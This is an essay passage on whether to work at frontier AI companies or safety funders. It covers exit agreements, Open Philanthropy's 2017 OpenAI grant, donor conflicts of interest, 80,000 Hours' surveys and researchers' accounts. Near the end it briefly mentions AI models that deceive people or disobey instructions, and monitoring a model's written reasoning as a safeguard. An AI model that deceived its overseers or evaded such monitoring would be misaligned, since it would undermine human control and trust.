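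The secrecy also misled outsiders. Before May 2024, someone who noticed that few former employees criticised OpenAI might reasonably have taken this as a good sign, not knowing that some of them had promised to keep quiet.

OpenAI abandoned the practice after a public outcry. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI said it would drop the clause from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

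Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that a small number of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. It said it was removing them and wouldn't enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. These are the companies' own accounts, and much less is public about the terms at Google DeepMind or xAI. 80,000 Hours thinks a company could still pressure former staff not to act against its interests.

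Current employees' public statements give some indication of how free they are to speak. After Coxon resigned, two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with some of his warnings, according to Nolan, and one of them put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. This suggests that Anthropic is fairly tolerant of criticism, at least of the whole industry. It is weaker evidence of how the company would treat a former employee who attacked one of its own decisions.

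A stock market listing reduces a company's power over former employees who want to sell their shares. After the lock-up, a former Anthropic employee can sell her vested shares to anyone, whereas a former OpenAI employee may still need the company to let her into a tender offer. A candidate can ask for the standard exit agreement before she accepts a job, when she has more bargaining power than she will on her last day. She can then check whether the company can cancel vested equity, exclude her from a sale or stop her from disclosing what she has signed.

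## Conflicts of interest and power at funders

A grantmaker isn't paid in AI company equity, so her job doesn't tie her savings to an AI company's share price. She also has no product launch that safety concerns might delay. But a handful of donors supply the money she gives away, a growing share of it may soon come from AI company staff, and she often decides whether people she knows get funding.

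### What a grantmaker gains and gives up

One person at a funder can change what a whole field works on. When co-founder Holden Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024, the organization credited him in a farewell notice with leading it to put much more weight on preventing global catastrophes, after he changed his own mind. During his time there, its grants grew from a few million dollars a year to many hundreds of millions. But farewell notices tend to overstate a person's role, and few grantmakers have a founder's influence.

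Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), cites Redwood Research as an example of what grants can achieve. Coefficient Giving helped start Redwood, and OpenAI later brought it in to analyse the attack on Hugging Face. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that this kind of organisation clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. He thinks funders should pay for such work because governments are slow and, as he said of the companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".

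A grantmaker reads proposals from competing groups, so she can spot gaps and duplicated work that no single group would notice. She can also fund a study that finds a model dangerous, and her employer won't lose a customer as a result.

On the other hand, she seldom finds out whether her decisions were right. Coefficient Giving's global health staff can at least estimate how many years of healthy life a grant will add. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, each dollar they spend has to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for a grant to an alignment laboratory, where success might mean that a catastrophe doesn't happen. Berger told Smith that the funder's early AI bets had "aged really well", but he was judging his own organisation's work, and a grantee can do well even if the money would have done more good elsewhere.

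A researcher who becomes a grantmaker will probably also lose some of her research skill, because she stops running experiments. AI changes so quickly that her technical knowledge may be out of date within a couple of years, and she then has to rely more on applicants and advisers. Her grantmaking experience is useful at other funders. For example, the OpenAI Foundation hired one of Berger's colleagues, Jacob Trefethen, to lead its work on disease. Carlsmith went from the same funder to Anthropic, but he is a philosopher, and his skills go out of date more slowly than a machine-learning engineer's.

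Karnofsky wrote that he left partly because philanthropy has "particular power dynamics that I'd like to move away from". A grantmaker may hear less honest criticism just as her decisions start to matter more, because former colleagues who need grants have little reason to tell her that her strategy is wrong. If she rejects a friend's proposal, the friend may lose their job. Applicants know who influences funding. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a nonprofit that funds research on wild animals, told Pollard that his relationships with philanthropic advisers may be more important than his contacts among Anthropic's staff.

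The grantmaker depends on her donors in turn. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had about $21 billion to give away in late 2025, roughly half of it in Good Ventures and the rest in Moskovitz's personal fortune. Coefficient Giving recommends almost all their grants, but when its staff find a promising project that doesn't suit Good Ventures, they have to find another donor. If the couple lost interest in AI, the grantmaker would lose most of her budget, however well she had spent it.

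### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, to spend as it liked over three years. In return Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its safety and governance work.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains the reasoning. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and the funder proposed this much larger partnership in reply. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, careful analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.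 The funder also hoped to understand the field better, get to know leading researchers and make safety work more respectable.

Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, advised it on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It wrote that it relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI to be one of the two leading organisations of its kind. It didn't say which advisers, but if Amodei and Christiano were among them, it was partly relying on OpenAI's staff to assess OpenAI.

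The funder could fairly have replied that few people understood the subject in 2017 and that most of them knew each other. This made advisers without ties hard to find, but it also made an opinion from outside the group more valuable.

Critics objected immediately. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the money was too little to matter to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting something else from the deal, which he thought was Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, which made the endorsement prominent.

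Open Philanthropy planned to review whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. The most informative public answer comes from an online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*. One participant, who had reread messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, said that a single board member's influence is hard to establish, but that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time thinking about safety and governance. In response to the charge that the grant had helped to create OpenAI, the participant said that OpenAI would almost certainly have started without it, and would probably have raised its next round of money before 2019 or received more from its original backers.

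Another participant compared research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough impressive enough to attract big investors. Then $30 million buys 30 draws and a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. But according to the discussion, OpenAI's original backers had also offered up to $1 billion. If all of that money was really available, OpenAI could have paid for 1,000 draws and would almost certainly have succeeded without the grant. The participant who proposed the analogy accepted that the grant's effect would then be small. The other participant, who had sat on the board of a different AI laboratory, rejected the analogy because investors there had responded to smaller successes and a good story.

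So the grant probably didn't create OpenAI, and the evidence that it changed OpenAI is thin. Later events suggest that the partnership fell short of the funder's hopes. In 2021 seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group had left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board the same year. If the people closest to him had lost faith in OpenAI's leaders while he was helping to oversee its safety work, his board seat hadn't brought much control. Still, OpenAI might have been worse without him.

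### Karnofsky's later jobs

Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, became president of the AI company Anthropic while he was helping to run the largest funder of AI safety. He disclosed that she owned equity in both OpenAI and Anthropic. When a critic asked about this, he said that she had pledged 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, though the pledge wasn't legally binding, and that she had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. He later declined to say how much she owned, because he thought readers didn't need the exact amount to interpret what he wrote.

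The critic also asked how Karnofsky would handle the conflict while he explored safety standards for AI companies, and complained that Open Philanthropy had decided in 2017 to stop publishing most disclosures like those it made about OpenAI. Karnofsky answered that he often opened meetings by mentioning his marriage. He thought he might only advise on standards, without formal power, or might decide that he couldn't work on them at all. He added that many of the people advising on standards would work at AI companies, and that their conflict was more direct than his.

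Holden Karnofsky helped to run Open Philanthropy until July 2023 and left in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He said he left because people still thought he did a lot of grantmaking when he no longer did. He wanted to end that confusion, especially since he was married to the president of a major AI company. He planned to stay on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for a while.

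Anthropic then hired him (Fortune, February 2025). He led the work on the new version of its responsible scaling policy that Anthropic announced in February 2026.

None of this shows that Karnofsky steered grants to help Anthropic, and he was more open about his conflict than most people in his position would have been. But disclosing the conflict didn't remove it, and he took years to step away from the funder. His career also illustrates a problem that recusal from individual grants can't solve. A grantmaker who might one day want a job at an AI company has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and she may not yet know that she will want the job.

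### The donors' stake in Anthropic

Moskovitz himself invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Tuna told Forbes India that this was before "it was obvious that these [AI] labs would make money", and said that neither the couple nor their foundation owns any of OpenAI. In early 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle to direct any large return to philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

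Forbes India valued the stake at about $500 million in mid-November 2025. Anthropic listed on the stock market a year later at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, about four times the valuation at which investors had bought shares in February 2026. If the nonprofit has kept its shares, they are probably worth well over $1 billion.

The transfer means that the couple can't spend the profits on themselves, but their philanthropy still benefits from Anthropic's success, because a higher share price gives them more to donate. Outsiders also can't easily check the separation, since the couple's spokesperson didn't name the nonprofit that holds the shares, according to Pollard.

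Even at $2 billion, though, the stake would be less than a tenth of the $21 billion the couple already had. They could lose the whole stake and keep funding AI safety at roughly the present rate. A grantmaker who worries about bias at Coefficient Giving probably has less reason to worry about these shares than about her colleagues' friendships with Anthropic's staff and the new donors her employer hopes to attract.

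### Grantees' reluctance to criticise

An organisation that gets most of its money from one funder has a reason not to annoy that funder. Open Philanthropy recognised this problem in 2017, when it wrote that it was often hesitant to provide too much of any organisation's budget. It was comfortable about OpenAI, which had plenty of money from other sources, but said this was less true of its other grantees working on AI risk.

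Grantees who are reluctant to criticize a funder can also become reluctant to criticize AI companies. A nonprofit might suppose, rightly or wrongly, that a funder with friends at Anthropic would dislike harsh criticism of the company. It might also hope for donations from Anthropic's staff. A grantee can soften a report for these reasons without any threat from the funder, who may not even know about the change.

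Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, says Coefficient Giving doesn't fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026). But a funder could also turn her group down because it doubts that protests work, and a rejected applicant isn't a neutral judge of the reasons. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the funder's internal assessment of PauseAI US.

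People in AI safety do criticise Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a body that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. This criticism shows that money has not silenced the whole field. It is much weaker evidence about the organisations that depend on Coefficient Giving, because journalists cannot quote people who keep quiet to protect a grant.

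The dependence also affects what the public can learn about it. Coefficient Giving is the primary funder of Transformer, which disclosed this in its article, and provides most of the money for 80,000 Hours' career advice. Transformer still published Elmore's accusation, so the relationship leaves room for criticism. But someone deciding whether to work at the funder should also talk to people it has never paid.

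### Donations from AI company staff

Donations from people at AI companies could make safety groups less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. TechCrunch estimates, according to UA.News, that Anthropic's employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion and that the company may add about $53 billion by matching their gifts. The total of $76 billion is more than three times the couple's $21 billion. If a tenth of the $76 billion went to AI safety over ten years, safety groups would receive about $760 million a year, compared with the $1 billion or more that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

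These are promises, and the lock-up will delay many of the gifts. By March 2026, Anthropic's staff had given just over $400,000 to the campaigns of four politicians who favour AI safety regulation, according to Transformer. Much less is public about the staff's gifts to safety nonprofits. Coefficient Giving's other donors had also done little to broaden AI safety funding by late 2025. They had given more than $300 million on its recommendations in two years, mostly for global health, according to Tuna's interview in *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice* (The Independent, 2025).

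Anthropic will also have its own money to give, because it has set aside 5% of its shares, worth roughly $80 billion at $95 each, for a Public Benefit Fund inside the company. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* quotes the company as suggesting that the fund might make "large donations to traditional nonprofits". If some of those nonprofits tested Anthropic's models, the company would be funding its own evaluators.

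Thousands of new donors would spread funding decisions more widely than one couple can if they decide for themselves, but many may not. Busy people with sudden wealth need advice, and Coefficient Giving offers it free to major donors. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new money. If a hundred donors all follow Coefficient Giving's recommendations, a grantee that has fallen out with it is hardly better off than before.

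The donors may also think alike. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. One forum user quoted by Transformer expected donors from the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Such hesitation would favour groups that test models or do alignment research over groups that want to stop the companies. This is a prediction, and some staff may well fund critics, but people who choose to work at Anthropic probably don't think the company should shut down.

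Most of the money would also depend on the same few share prices. Transformer valued the Anthropic founders' pledges at $37.8 billion in March 2026, and by the listing in November they were worth $112 billion. They could shrink just as quickly. The technology site TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations. If a nonprofit with a budget of $10 million got 60% of it from Anthropic's staff, and they halved their gifts when the share price halved, it would lose $3 million. The nonprofit could cause that loss itself by publishing a report on a dangerous model that made the share price fall.

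The nonprofits have lost a rich donor before. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, groups that had counted on grants from its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had to do without the money or return what they had received. Jeff Kaufman, who works at a biosecurity nonprofit, told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares, even if the AI industry collapsed. Grantees could still lose future grants, however.

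The new money will probably come from a wider range of donors but from fewer industries. Moskovitz's fortune has an advantage here because he made it mostly at Facebook, before the AI boom.

### Recusal and other safeguards

Coefficient Giving makes every grantmaker list the relationships and investments that might conflict with her work, including family, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and update the list at least once a year. According to its *Conflict of Interest Policy*, its lawyers then consult the leadership and choose a remedy. They may tell the people who approve the grant about the conflict, ask an independent reviewer to assess the grant, or take the grantmaker off it.

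The policy also bans staff from trading in companies on a restricted list, though they can hold index funds. It generally discourages them from joining grantees' boards and suggests attending as observers instead, because a board member owes loyalty to the grantee. Under this policy, Karnofsky would have needed a special reason to take the OpenAI seat. The funder therefore appears to be more cautious about board seats than it was in 2017, whether or not it regrets that grant.

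Recusal works best when conflicts are rare. A grantmaker who once worked with an applicant can pass the file to a colleague, but the colleague may know the applicant too. There are only a few dozen AI safety grantmakers in the world, so the reviewer with no ties may be the one who understands the proposal least. The lawyers consider who else could review the proposal when they choose a remedy, so they may have to settle for a weaker one. When the person with the conflict is a leader, as Karnofsky was, the lawyers have to restrain one of the people they consult.

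Staff who disclose a conflict inside the funder are telling someone who can act on it, which a note to readers doesn't do. But a typical grant needs only one approver besides the grantmaker, so very few people may see a private disclosure. The policy covers staff, and its public summary has no rule for the donors' own investments.

Grantees can limit conflicts of interest by refusing some money. METR told Transformer that it takes no donations from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that in practice it has generally been stricter. Epoch AI does accept money from large AI companies. Transformer found that three other nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, had no published policy on gifts from the companies' staff. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, refuses gifts from employees of companies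 that build the most advanced AI.

Anthropic's new scaling policy requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has pointed out that this may be hard, since many Anthropic staff belong socially to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to review the company. Those nonprofits could then depend on Anthropic shareholders even if they owned no shares themselves. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, and that the whole industry needs some way to be held accountable. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a critical essay on a forum for effective altruists, raises the same worry that a company's workers could become the main funders of its overseers.

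Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he didn't think it had the same personal stakes in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies do. That is fair as far as ownership goes, but the funder wants to advise donors who work at Anthropic, which gives it a reason to keep them happy. In its written policy, Coefficient Giving instead defends close ties on the grounds that they give its staff useful information. They probably do, and a grantmaker who knew nobody in the field would make worse grants in other ways.

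The funder has admitted that it supplies a large share of the money for AI safety, and has asked other donors to "correct our blind spots". Berger said in July 2026 that he didn't expect the funder to dominate the new wave of giving. Without waiting for new donors, it could pay people with no ties to AI companies to check for blind spots by re-examining a sample of its grants and refusals. The public summary of its policy doesn't require an independent reviewer to come from outside the organisation. Outsiders who read the file on PauseAI US, for example, could say whether the staff had judged the group on its merits.

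## What surveyed experts and career advisers recommend

80,000 Hours' review of jobs at AI companies draws on three surveys that asked people it regards as experts for their advice. It has published the answers to one of the surveys.

### The published survey

For that survey, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should be open to jobs that also make AI more capable. It chose the people it thought were best informed, knowing that they held a range of views. Eleven replied, and *Anonymous advice* contains their answers in full, without names or employers. They wrote before the review first appeared in June 2023, and one seems to have written before OpenAI released GPT-4.

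80,000 Hours didn't count the answers for and against. Roughly sorted, they divide like this:

| View of capabilities jobs | Respondents | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly against | 3 | They hasten a catastrophe that nobody knows how to prevent |
| Mixed or sceptical | 3 | It depends on the project, and some safety work needs capabilities work |
| Open, usually with conditions | 5 | The skills and influence gained outweigh one person's contribution |

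One opponent accepts that some alignment work will get easier once artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can) exists, but thinks this is a poor reason to build it sooner. Suppose a problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and humanity survives for five years after inventing AGI. Researchers could solve half the problem in those five years, but they would need ten years beforehand to solve the other half. If AGI is less than ten years away, they already have too little time, and capabilities work leaves them with even less.

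Several of the people who were open to these jobs doubted that one more employee would speed up progress much, and one of them made the 1/6,000 argument about conference authors. Another opponent replied, in effect, that progress depends heavily on a few top researchers, so a very talented person who chooses safety over capabilities both slows capabilities and speeds up safety. The two sides may have different people in mind, since a new graduate can more easily claim to have a negligible effect than a famous researcher can.

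One respondent reasoned that companies might race less if they trusted each other. This respondent would approve of someone taking a capabilities job if that person could reduce by 1% a leading company's estimate of the chance that another would betray it, though a 0.1% reduction might be too small. Nobody can measure such a change, and the respondent advised people who can't judge social situations well to avoid capabilities research altogether.

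Even respondents who favoured some capabilities jobs warned that these jobs could change employees' views. One had seen people at these companies come to believe that alignment will be fairly easy, and attributed this largely to wishful thinking and conformity. Another wouldn't be surprised if someone joined OpenAI to learn skills, made friends there and stopped worrying about AI risk without hearing an argument that would have convinced her at the start. Both thought people could reduce this danger by working outside the companies for part of their careers or keeping friends who worry about AI.

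The respondents' reasons are more useful than the survey's totals. 80,000 Hours chose whom to ask from people it knew of, and half of them didn't answer. Even in a random sample, five out of 11 would be compatible with anywhere from about 17% to 77% of experts being open to these jobs. Anonymity probably made the answers franker, but it also hides whether a respondent worked at an AI company or owned shares in one. This matters because the review repeats some answers almost word for word. Its advice to be "an employee who pays attention", and to avoid getting into a position where it is hard to leave, comes from a single respondent.

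Much less is public about the two follow-up surveys. 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many people it asked, how many answered or how their answers split. It also has a conflict of interest, because Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder and has ties to Anthropic and OpenAI that it discloses in the review. It isn't clear which way this would bias the advice, because the funder now encourages staff at AI companies to leave and start their own projects.

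### How the advice became more cautious

In its first edition, 80,000 Hours listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance and security as an advantage of working at an AI company. It said OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety". It thought advancing capabilities was probably harmful overall, but that many capabilities jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. One reader compared the question to whether to work for an oil company, including in its non-renewable business.

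80,000 Hours's August 2024 revision no longer lists influence over an AI company among the main advantages of working there. It adds a warning that money and social pressure can make it harder to think objectively about risk, and argues that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up dangerous AI. The overall verdict is still "it's complicated", and 80,000 Hours still thinks an AI company is the best place for some of its readers.

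80,000 Hours said events since the first edition had made it more concerned. In autumn 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman for alleged dishonesty. After employees threatened to leave, Altman regained control and replaced the board. During the struggle, he seemed willing to take the staff to Microsoft, where OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity wouldn't have bound them. In spring 2024, several senior members of the superalignment team resigned, OpenAI dissolved the team, and the public learned about the company's exit agreements.

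All of these events happened at one company, so they are weaker evidence about Anthropic or Google DeepMind. 80,000 Hours is cautious about the other companies too because it thinks they face the same commercial pressure, which will make them behave more alike.

Some critics thought 80,000 Hours should have gone further, and one asked it to remove OpenAI from its job board. 80,000 Hours kept some of OpenAI's vacancies, arguing that talented people could still do important work in them, and linked the listings to the review.

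Parts of the review are out of date. In September 2026 it still described the industry as it was in summer 2024, with Meta among the four leading companies and xAI only a contender. It also cited a scorecard from that time that ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second on avoiding extreme risks. A candidate comparing employers would need newer evidence.

### Career capital when time may be short

80,000 Hours defines career capital as the skills, contacts, reputation, savings and character that make later work more effective. It considers AI companies among the best places to gain career capital for AI safety, because employees see how the newest systems work, meet influential people and get an impressive line on their CVs. It thinks that for someone early in her career, gaining career capital can matter more than what she achieves in the job.

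Mowshowitz strongly disagrees when the job is to build more powerful AI. He told 80,000 Hours' podcast that it is reasonable to join a company to do real safety work, but that gaining career capital and hoping to influence the company's outlook don't justify helping to build a technology one fears.

The case for career capital also depends on how long she has to use it. In the review, 80,000 Hours wrote that companies might build very powerful general AI "in the next few decades". Its co-founder Benjamin Todd now plans for three scenarios. In the fastest, AI companies automate their own research within one to four years. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he recommends comparing jobs by their impact, career capital, personal fit, job satisfaction and how much they would teach a person about which work suits her. He gives career capital and exploration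 less weight when timelines are shorter, but would still plan for at least five or ten years, since there may be a lot to do after AGI arrives.

Todd says that someone who spends a year making herself 20% more productive gets the time back in roughly four or five years, so the training is worthwhile even with a five-year horizon. This is slightly too optimistic if she produces nothing while she trains. Over five years she would do 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 years' worth of work, compared with five without the training. She would break even after six years, or after three if the training made her 50% more productive. An employee of an AI company does produce something while she learns, but in a capabilities job her work may be the source of the harm.

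80,000 Hours' 2026 page *What should you do next?* is more urgent, telling staff at AI companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Its examples are a group of current OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities, and two people who left the company. Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the UK's AISI, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress.

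This doesn't quite contradict the older advice that the hope of changing a company shouldn't be a big reason to join it, because someone who already works there may as well use whatever influence she has. But 80,000 Hours uses the page to promote its advising service, so it has a reason to pick encouraging examples.

### Personal fit, stress and change of character

80,000 Hours thinks people do more good at an AI company if they:

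- understand the risks from AI very well;
- question the effects of their own work;
- can follow strict security rules;
- are financially and psychologically ready to leave;
- are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure.

It adds good social skills for anyone whose job depends on persuading others. The first edition said more bluntly that people who fail the last three tests on the list should probably not join.

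Savings are the easiest of these to check. In 2023 80,000 Hours recommended enough to live on for six to twelve months.

Resistance to social pressure is much harder to judge, because people in the bias experiments greatly underestimated how much their roles had affected them. A candidate might do better to look at her past behaviour, such as whether she has ever refused a manager's request or given up something valuable on principle. She could also ask friends who have seen her disagree with a group.

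80,000 Hours lists stress as one of the main disadvantages of working at an AI company, because a conscientious employee has to keep asking whether her work is harmful. Her work can change without her noticing that the change matters, and 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for jobs in reducing catastrophic risk. Speaking up is also stressful. One reader of the 2024 revision reported being wary of speaking out for the rest of their time at a software company after representing about 100 colleagues in a pay dispute there.

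80,000 Hours thinks working at a leading AI company is unlikely to completely reverse someone's views, because these companies take AI risk at least somewhat seriously. A smaller shift might be harder to notice. It advises employees to keep friends outside the company, so that their social circle doesn't consist entirely of people whose incomes depend on the company's success. High pay and prestige are advantages of the job, but they also make it harder to leave.

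### The advice never to join

In *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (June 2025), Joe Rogero says he always advises software engineers against joining one, even to do safety research. He works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that is very pessimistic about current AI development and is among the employers he recommends instead.

His central premise is that no company is on track to align an AI smarter than people, and that most safety work at the companies either helps them build stronger models or gives them an excuse to do so. He credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with important safety research, but thinks it is too little, too late, and that one more researcher won't change this. If he is right, even an excellent safety researcher does little good at an AI company and may do harm.

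It seems doubtful that AI companies with no alignment researchers could align AI by having their capabilities staff follow a reliable method discovered by outsiders, although a reader who asked about this was told they could. Rohin Shah, a leader of safety work at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin that his team's main difficulty is no longer finding the ideal approach but getting obviously useful measures adopted inside a complicated organisation. Shah has an interest in recruiting people for this work, but he also knows much more about it than an outsider could.

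One reader thought that if a company had a 20% chance of aligning superintelligence, a researcher who raised this to 20.01% would have achieved something incredible. Another asked what would follow if nonprofits, given enough time, had an 80% chance of solving the problem. If either solution would be enough and the chances are independent, the researcher's 0.01 percentage points help only in the 20% of cases where the nonprofits fail, and so add 0.002 points to the overall chance of success. She would cancel out this gain if her work sped up AI enough to lower the nonprofits' chance by 0.0025 points.

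With a 10% chance for the nonprofits instead, she could reduce it by about 0.011 points before doing net harm, more than four times as much. Someone who expects the nonprofits to solve the problem should therefore worry much more about acceleration than someone who doesn't. No good evidence supports either figure, and the calculation assumes that companies would adopt a nonprofit's solution.

Rogero's premise that a newcomer has no realistic chance of slowing a company down has more support. He points out that many safety-minded people left OpenAI, and 80,000 Hours is nearly as sceptical about changing a company's decisions. But this scepticism doesn't count against a researcher who joins to develop a safety technique rather than to change the company's strategy.

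He also rejects the argument that working at these companies builds career capital. In his view, anyone good enough to get a machine-learning research job there can already do good research elsewhere, and the companies offer little mentoring. The first point is plausible for experienced applicants, though someone who can do good research elsewhere may still learn more at a company. The amount of mentoring depends on the team. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says he tries to help its members grow as researchers, and that the quality of a manager or PhD supervisor matters enormously and varies a lot.

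### Advice from inside Google DeepMind

Nanda told Wiblin in July 2025 that joining an AI company out of concern for safety is probably better than nothing, but that having a plan is much better. He used to assume that a company would already do anything good for both profit and safety, and would block anything unprofitable. He now thinks this is "incredibly wrong". Managers are busy, and machine-learning researchers tend to fix today's problems rather than prepare for future ones, so useful measures can go undone for a long time even when nobody objects.

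According to Nanda, a few senior safety staff at Google DeepMind, such as Shah and Anca Dragan, push executives for changes, and the rest help by showing that a technique works, making it cheaper or writing the code. Leaders can more easily approve a safeguard that already exists. A junior engineer can therefore be useful without much influence, as long as the senior people she supports have influence and use it well.

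Unlike Rogero, Nanda doesn't distrust safety work for improving the product. Safety research aims to make models do what people want, which customers also want. He asks whether a project advances safety more than general capabilities. A company driven only by commercial pressure would probably rush to fix a fault by training the model on more examples of good behaviour. He expects this to fail for a model that deceives people, so he wants other tools ready in advance, such as monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

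Nanda wants every frontier company to have an excellent safety team, but he wouldn't send everyone to the companies that care least about safety. People who do well there know how to get things done in an organisation, create their own opportunities, and work without resentment alongside colleagues they disagree with on important matters. They also have to think independently. Nanda finds it takes effort to hold views very different from those around him, and he advises anyone who is no better at this than he is to stay away from such companies.

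## Accounts by people who joined, stayed or left

When Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025, he worried about losing his independence of mind and explained publicly how he hoped to keep it. Since then, several researchers have explained why they left AI companies, and a few of their colleagues have said they share their fears but are staying. These people are the best source on their own reasons, the mood at work and how their minds changed, but they can't reliably tell us how many of their colleagues agree with them.

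### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

At Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith led a team that examined the beliefs behind the funder's AI strategy. The team wanted its reasoning to be clear enough that a thoughtful reader who didn't trust the staff could follow it and find the mistakes. He felt lucky to have had years to work out what he thought, because he often met people in AI who wished for the same. He remembered a dinner with grantmakers in global health who felt the weight of a decision about which children would live. His own work was on much more abstract risks, and he found it easy to lose emotional contact with what was at stake.

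At Anthropic he would help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave, a task he thought suited a philosopher. He himself raised the objection that most of the danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. Writing "do not take over the world" is easy compared with building a model that reliably obeys. He gave this argument some weight but still thought the work was worth trying. He was also finishing a series of essays on how to solve alignment, and hoped that working inside a company would show him what he had missed in them.

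He treated the move as a trial. He wasn't confident that Anthropic was the best place for him, but he thought it plausible enough to be worth finding out. He thought that if he left, it would most likely be for better work elsewhere rather than because he had changed his mind about the ethics.

A trial is more convincing if the person says beforehand what would count as failure. Carlsmith said he would see it as a strong reason to leave Anthropic if he ended up unable to do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wanted. Anthropic has to approve anything he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also agreed to keep the communications staff informally updated about what he planned to write on AI. He still expected some difficulty from confidential information, social pressure,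 lack of time and the way readers treat an employee's opinions.

These terms protect Carlsmith's opinions on AI in general, but they let Anthropic veto what he says about how it decides what Claude should value, the subject on which outsiders could learn most from him. He was already well known for his essays when he negotiated the terms, and a less well-known recruit might not get them.

He was less specific about what Anthropic would have to do to make him leave. He thought a time might come when it should drop out of the race on its own, and a reader asked what conditions would justify that. Holden Karnofsky, who also moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, though less directly, had answered a similar question from Rob Wiblin. Speaking for himself, he said that no particular level of capability would decide it. He would not want to help develop an AI that could do unlimited harm and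 showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his answer would depend on what a pause could achieve. A pause might persuade governments to regulate and other companies to stop, or people might laugh and carry on.

In the unclear case, which is the likely one, Karnofsky would make a political judgement after consulting Anthropic's policy team and people with contacts at other companies. That is sensible for an executive but a weak safeguard for an employee who fears her views will drift, because she would be consulting the people who might have changed them.

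Carlsmith took some precautions against drifting toward his colleagues' views. He had published his main views on AI before he joined, and he planned to stay in touch with people who held a range of opinions. He didn't rule out moving closer to his colleagues' views, since he might learn good reasons to. That seems fair, and outsiders can compare his later writing with his earlier essays. If he one day puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%, they can ask what changed his mind, although part of the answer may be confidential.

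He also tried to limit how much his move would look like an endorsement of Anthropic. He admitted that it partly was, because he felt more comfortable there than he would at some of its competitors. But he believed he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person there, and thought he might have pushed harder for regulation. He wrote of the work he was about to start, "This is not a game humanity is ready to play." If he came to think the job was a mistake, he hoped simply to say so and leave.

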